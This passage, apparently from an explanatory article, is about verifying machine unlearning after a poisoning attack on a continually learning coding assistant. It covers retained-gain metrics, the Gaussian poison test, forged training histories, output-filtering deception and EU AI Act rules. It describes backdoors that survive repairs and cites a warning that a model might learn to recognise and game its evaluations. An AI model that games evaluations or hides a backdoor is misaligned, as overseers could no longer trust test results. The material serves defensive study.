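If the assistant solved 60% of a set of programming tasks on day 30 and 70% on day 90, a repaired model that solves 68% has kept 80% of the gain. A score below 60% means the repair also damaged abilities from before the attack. The tasks should be scored against reliable answers, including security checks, rather than by user satisfaction, which on day 90 may partly reflect the attacker's influence.

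The operator should calculate this share separately for each kind of task and each group of users, because an average can hide the loss of a whole group's feedback. That loss can happen even when the operator performs the removal perfectly. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which honest retraining without a tenth of the training images lowered an image classifier's test score from 85.3 to 83.1. When the removed images came unevenly from the classes, the score fell from 85.4 to 65.2. The experiment used classes of images, but removing a forget set that contains most of one group's ratings could do similar harm to an assistant.

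A small group needs as many test questions as a large one, because chance could hide a loss in that group if there were fewer. Asking all the models the same questions makes comparisons between them less noisy.

### Why one combined score misleads

Suppose the operator tries all three repairs. The rerun leaves out all 380 suspect accounts, which happen to include most of the assistant's 180 Welsh-speaking users. The approximate repair uses a shorter list, with only the accounts that have the strongest evidence against them. The results below are invented.

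| Measure | Rollback | Rerun | Approximate unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure programs, known prompts | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Insecure programs, reworded prompts | 5% | 7% | 19% |
| Insecure programs after training on 50 poisoned ratings | 9% | 10% | 27% |
| Gain kept, all users | 0% | 96% | 92% |
| Gain kept, Welsh speakers | 0% | 20% | 90% |
| Combined score | 50 | 96 | 96 |

The combined score averages the overall gain kept and the share of the attack removed on known prompts. The attack raised the share of insecure programs from 5% to 30%, so a repair that lowers it to 6% has removed 24 of those 25 points, or 96%. The rerun and approximate unlearning get the same score, but approximate unlearning has mostly hidden the attack, and the rerun has discarded most of what Welsh speakers taught the assistant. Welsh speakers are less than 1% of users, so their loss barely lowers the score.

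The operator could fix the rerun by reviewing the Welsh-speaking accounts and restoring the honest ones. More training on general feedback would raise the combined score without solving either problem, so a separate pass mark for each measure is safer.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, scored eleven unlearning methods for language models separately on forgetting, retained ability, whether an outsider could tell what the developer had removed, and whether the developer could show evidence of removal. No method passed all four measures. NPO passed all but retained ability, a failure that a good average score could have hidden.

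### The Gaussian poison test

Pawelczyk and colleagues designed a test that detects traces too faint to affect a model's answers. It marks some training examples with random noise and looks for that noise in the model after unlearning:

1. Choose a small share of the training examples at random, such as 1.5%.
2. Add a different random pattern ξ to each one's input, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with standard deviation ε, and save the patterns.
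3. Train the model on all the data, including the marked examples.
4. Apply the unlearning method with the marked examples as the forget set.
5. For each marked example, take the original input without noise and calculate g, the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. It shows which small changes to the input would raise the model's error fastest.
6. Measure how well the gradient matches the saved noise:

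I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖)

7. Repeat step 6 with fresh noise that the model has never seen, and compare the two sets of scores.

For example, if g is (3, 4) and ε is 1, the pattern (1, 2) scores 11/5 = 2.2 and the pattern (2, −1) scores 0.4. Fresh noise is independent of the model, so its scores average zero with a standard deviation of 1. Training on the saved noise makes the model match it slightly, which raises that noise's average score. After perfect unlearning, scores for saved and fresh noise should have the same distribution.

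The effect on any one example is small. If the average score is 0.3, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of fresh patterns correctly flags only about 2% of saved patterns. But marking 1.5% of 50,000 images gives 750 scores, and their average has a standard error of about 0.04. An average of 0.3 would therefore be very strong evidence of a remaining trace.

The Gaussian test showed that none of the eight methods had fully removed the marked examples. Most of them looked successful under a standard membership test, which uses a model's loss to estimate whether an example was in its training data. The Gaussian test also needs only one training run, while the more accurate membership tests may need hundreds of extra models for comparison.

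Passing the Gaussian test doesn't prove that a method can remove a real attack. Two methods reduced the noise trace in a version of GPT-2 that classified film reviews, but failed to remove a backdoor from a version that wrote its verdict as text. An attacker's examples all push the model towards the same behaviour, which random noise doesn't do.

The tester also has to mark the examples before training, so an operator that starts on day 90 can't use the test on the attacker's ratings. The operator could instead mark a few trusted examples in every daily update and include them in the forget set of any later repair. A remaining trace would show that the repair was incomplete, but a clean result would give no evidence about poison the operator had not found. The test would also need some adapting for an assistant, because the tester has to add the noise to the numbers that represent words.

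### Why the weights can't prove forgetting

The operator can run these tests itself, but a customer or regulator may have to take its word for the results. Publishing the weights wouldn't prove what data the model was trained on, because different data can produce the same weights. Suppose the one-weight model trains on batches, and its weight moves halfway to each batch's average. A batch of 4 and the attacker's 20 averages 12, as does a batch of 10 and 14. A dishonest operator could keep the poisoned model and claim to have trained it on 10 and 14.

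In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed that an operator could forge a whole training history in this way. A genuine history lists the checkpoints, the batch used at each step and the training settings, so a verifier can repeat the steps. To forge one, the operator tries many random batches in place of each batch that contained the unwanted example, all without that example, and records the one whose update is closest to the original. Larger batches make this easier because their averages vary less. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged updates for a small digit classifier differed from the real ones by a distance of only about 10⁻⁶. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an operator can prove forgetting only by showing, under outside scrutiny, that it followed a suitable procedure.

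Existing forgeries are easier to detect than this suggests. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the small errors that occur when someone honestly repeats a training step. At standard numerical precision, forging a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times as large as these. Forging one example in a large batch sometimes produced errors much closer to the honest ones. An honest repeat had no error when it used the same hardware and software, with settings that fix the order of calculations. Repeating the step on a different graphics processor produced errors of up to about 10⁻⁶, so a verifier who didn't know the original hardware might reject an honest history.

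Zhang and colleagues found a way around even an exact check. Their dishonest operator retrains the model, but replaces each unwanted example with a similar one from the same class. The training history is accurate, so repeating it doesn't expose the substitution. When the removed images were a random sample, the operator gained little, and the model did about as well on those images as an honestly retrained one. When removal was uneven, one version of the method scored 76.5 on test images, compared with 65.2 for honest retraining. The method is more worrying for privacy than for poisoning, because replacing a mislabelled image containing a trigger with a correctly labelled image still stops the backdoor from working.

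A log detailed enough for a rerun would also help a verifier, especially if it recorded the numerical precision and the hardware and software versions. The operator could give an outside party a cryptographic fingerprint of the log before any removal request. The operator then couldn't choose convenient replacement examples in a rerun that kept the original order and only skipped the forget set. Thudi and colleagues suggest that auditors may also need to control where the data came from. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs of unlearning with defences against both ways of choosing substitute examples.

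Checking the model's answers from outside is even less reliable. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) left an image classifier's internal processing intact and either changed only its final layer or intercepted queries about the supposedly forgotten images. These deceptive models passed output-based checks about 97% of the time. Their alternative check compares internal signals before and after the repair, and requires at least two of four measures to change more for the forget set than for similar retained data. It rejected over 99% of the deceptive models. An honest operator could be misled in the same way by testing the assistant behind a filter that blocks the known trigger, so it should also test the model without the filter.

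### Results that expire

In the invented example, the repaired assistant keeps training, so even if it passes every test on day 95, its weights will be different on day 96. Later training can revive a hidden behaviour or strengthen one that was almost absent, so the operator should repeat the removal test after every update for at least the first few weeks. The operator should also repeat the preservation test, because new training can cause catastrophic forgetting.

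Frequent testing produces false alarms. A test that wrongly signals a problem 5% of the time has a 79% chance of doing so at least once in 30 independent daily runs (1 − 0.95³⁰). The operator can check an alarm with fresh prompts before withdrawing a model. The operator should also keep test prompts and answers out of the feedback stream. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a continually learning model might learn to pass its evaluations, or to recognise them and behave more cautiously than usual.

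The same problem affects a government institute's safety evaluation, because the institute tests one version of the model and users soon talk to another. A report that CodeBot, the hypothetical coding assistant, refuses to write malware becomes less reliable with each update. The Oxford proposals include stating how long an evaluation remains valid and giving regulators continuous access to the changing model.

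The Oxford researchers also propose drift limits, which would require a model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. Exceeding the limit would trigger a new evaluation. Suppose CodeBot refused 98% of malware requests when tested, and the limit is a drop of two percentage points. If each daily update lowers the rate by 0.1 points, comparing each version with the previous day's may never raise an alarm, but CodeBot reaches the limit after 20 days.

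The usefulness of a drift limit depends on how it measures distance. A limit on average behaviour could miss a backdoor but be triggered by a useful update about a new programming library. Separate limits for refusals, secure code and other important behaviours would work better.

The Oxford researchers also propose requiring detailed logs of what a model learned after deployment, so that investigators can work out when and why its behaviour changed. An operator that keeps enough records for a rerun already has most of this information. The researchers hope that checks of a model's internal mechanisms could one day show whether the parts responsible for refusals survive each update. They acknowledge that none of these ideas is fully developed.

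### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act includes rules for systems that keep learning, though they don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. If they continue to learn after release, their developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must address any such feedback loops. A loop of this kind could form if honest users approve insecure programs written by a poisoned assistant.

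Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised attempts to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, their security must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning. The article doesn't prescribe a method of unlearning or set a maximum attack success rate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models.

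The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. An ordinary coding assistant would probably fall outside both groups, but Article 15 could apply if a company used the same continually learning model to screen job applicants.
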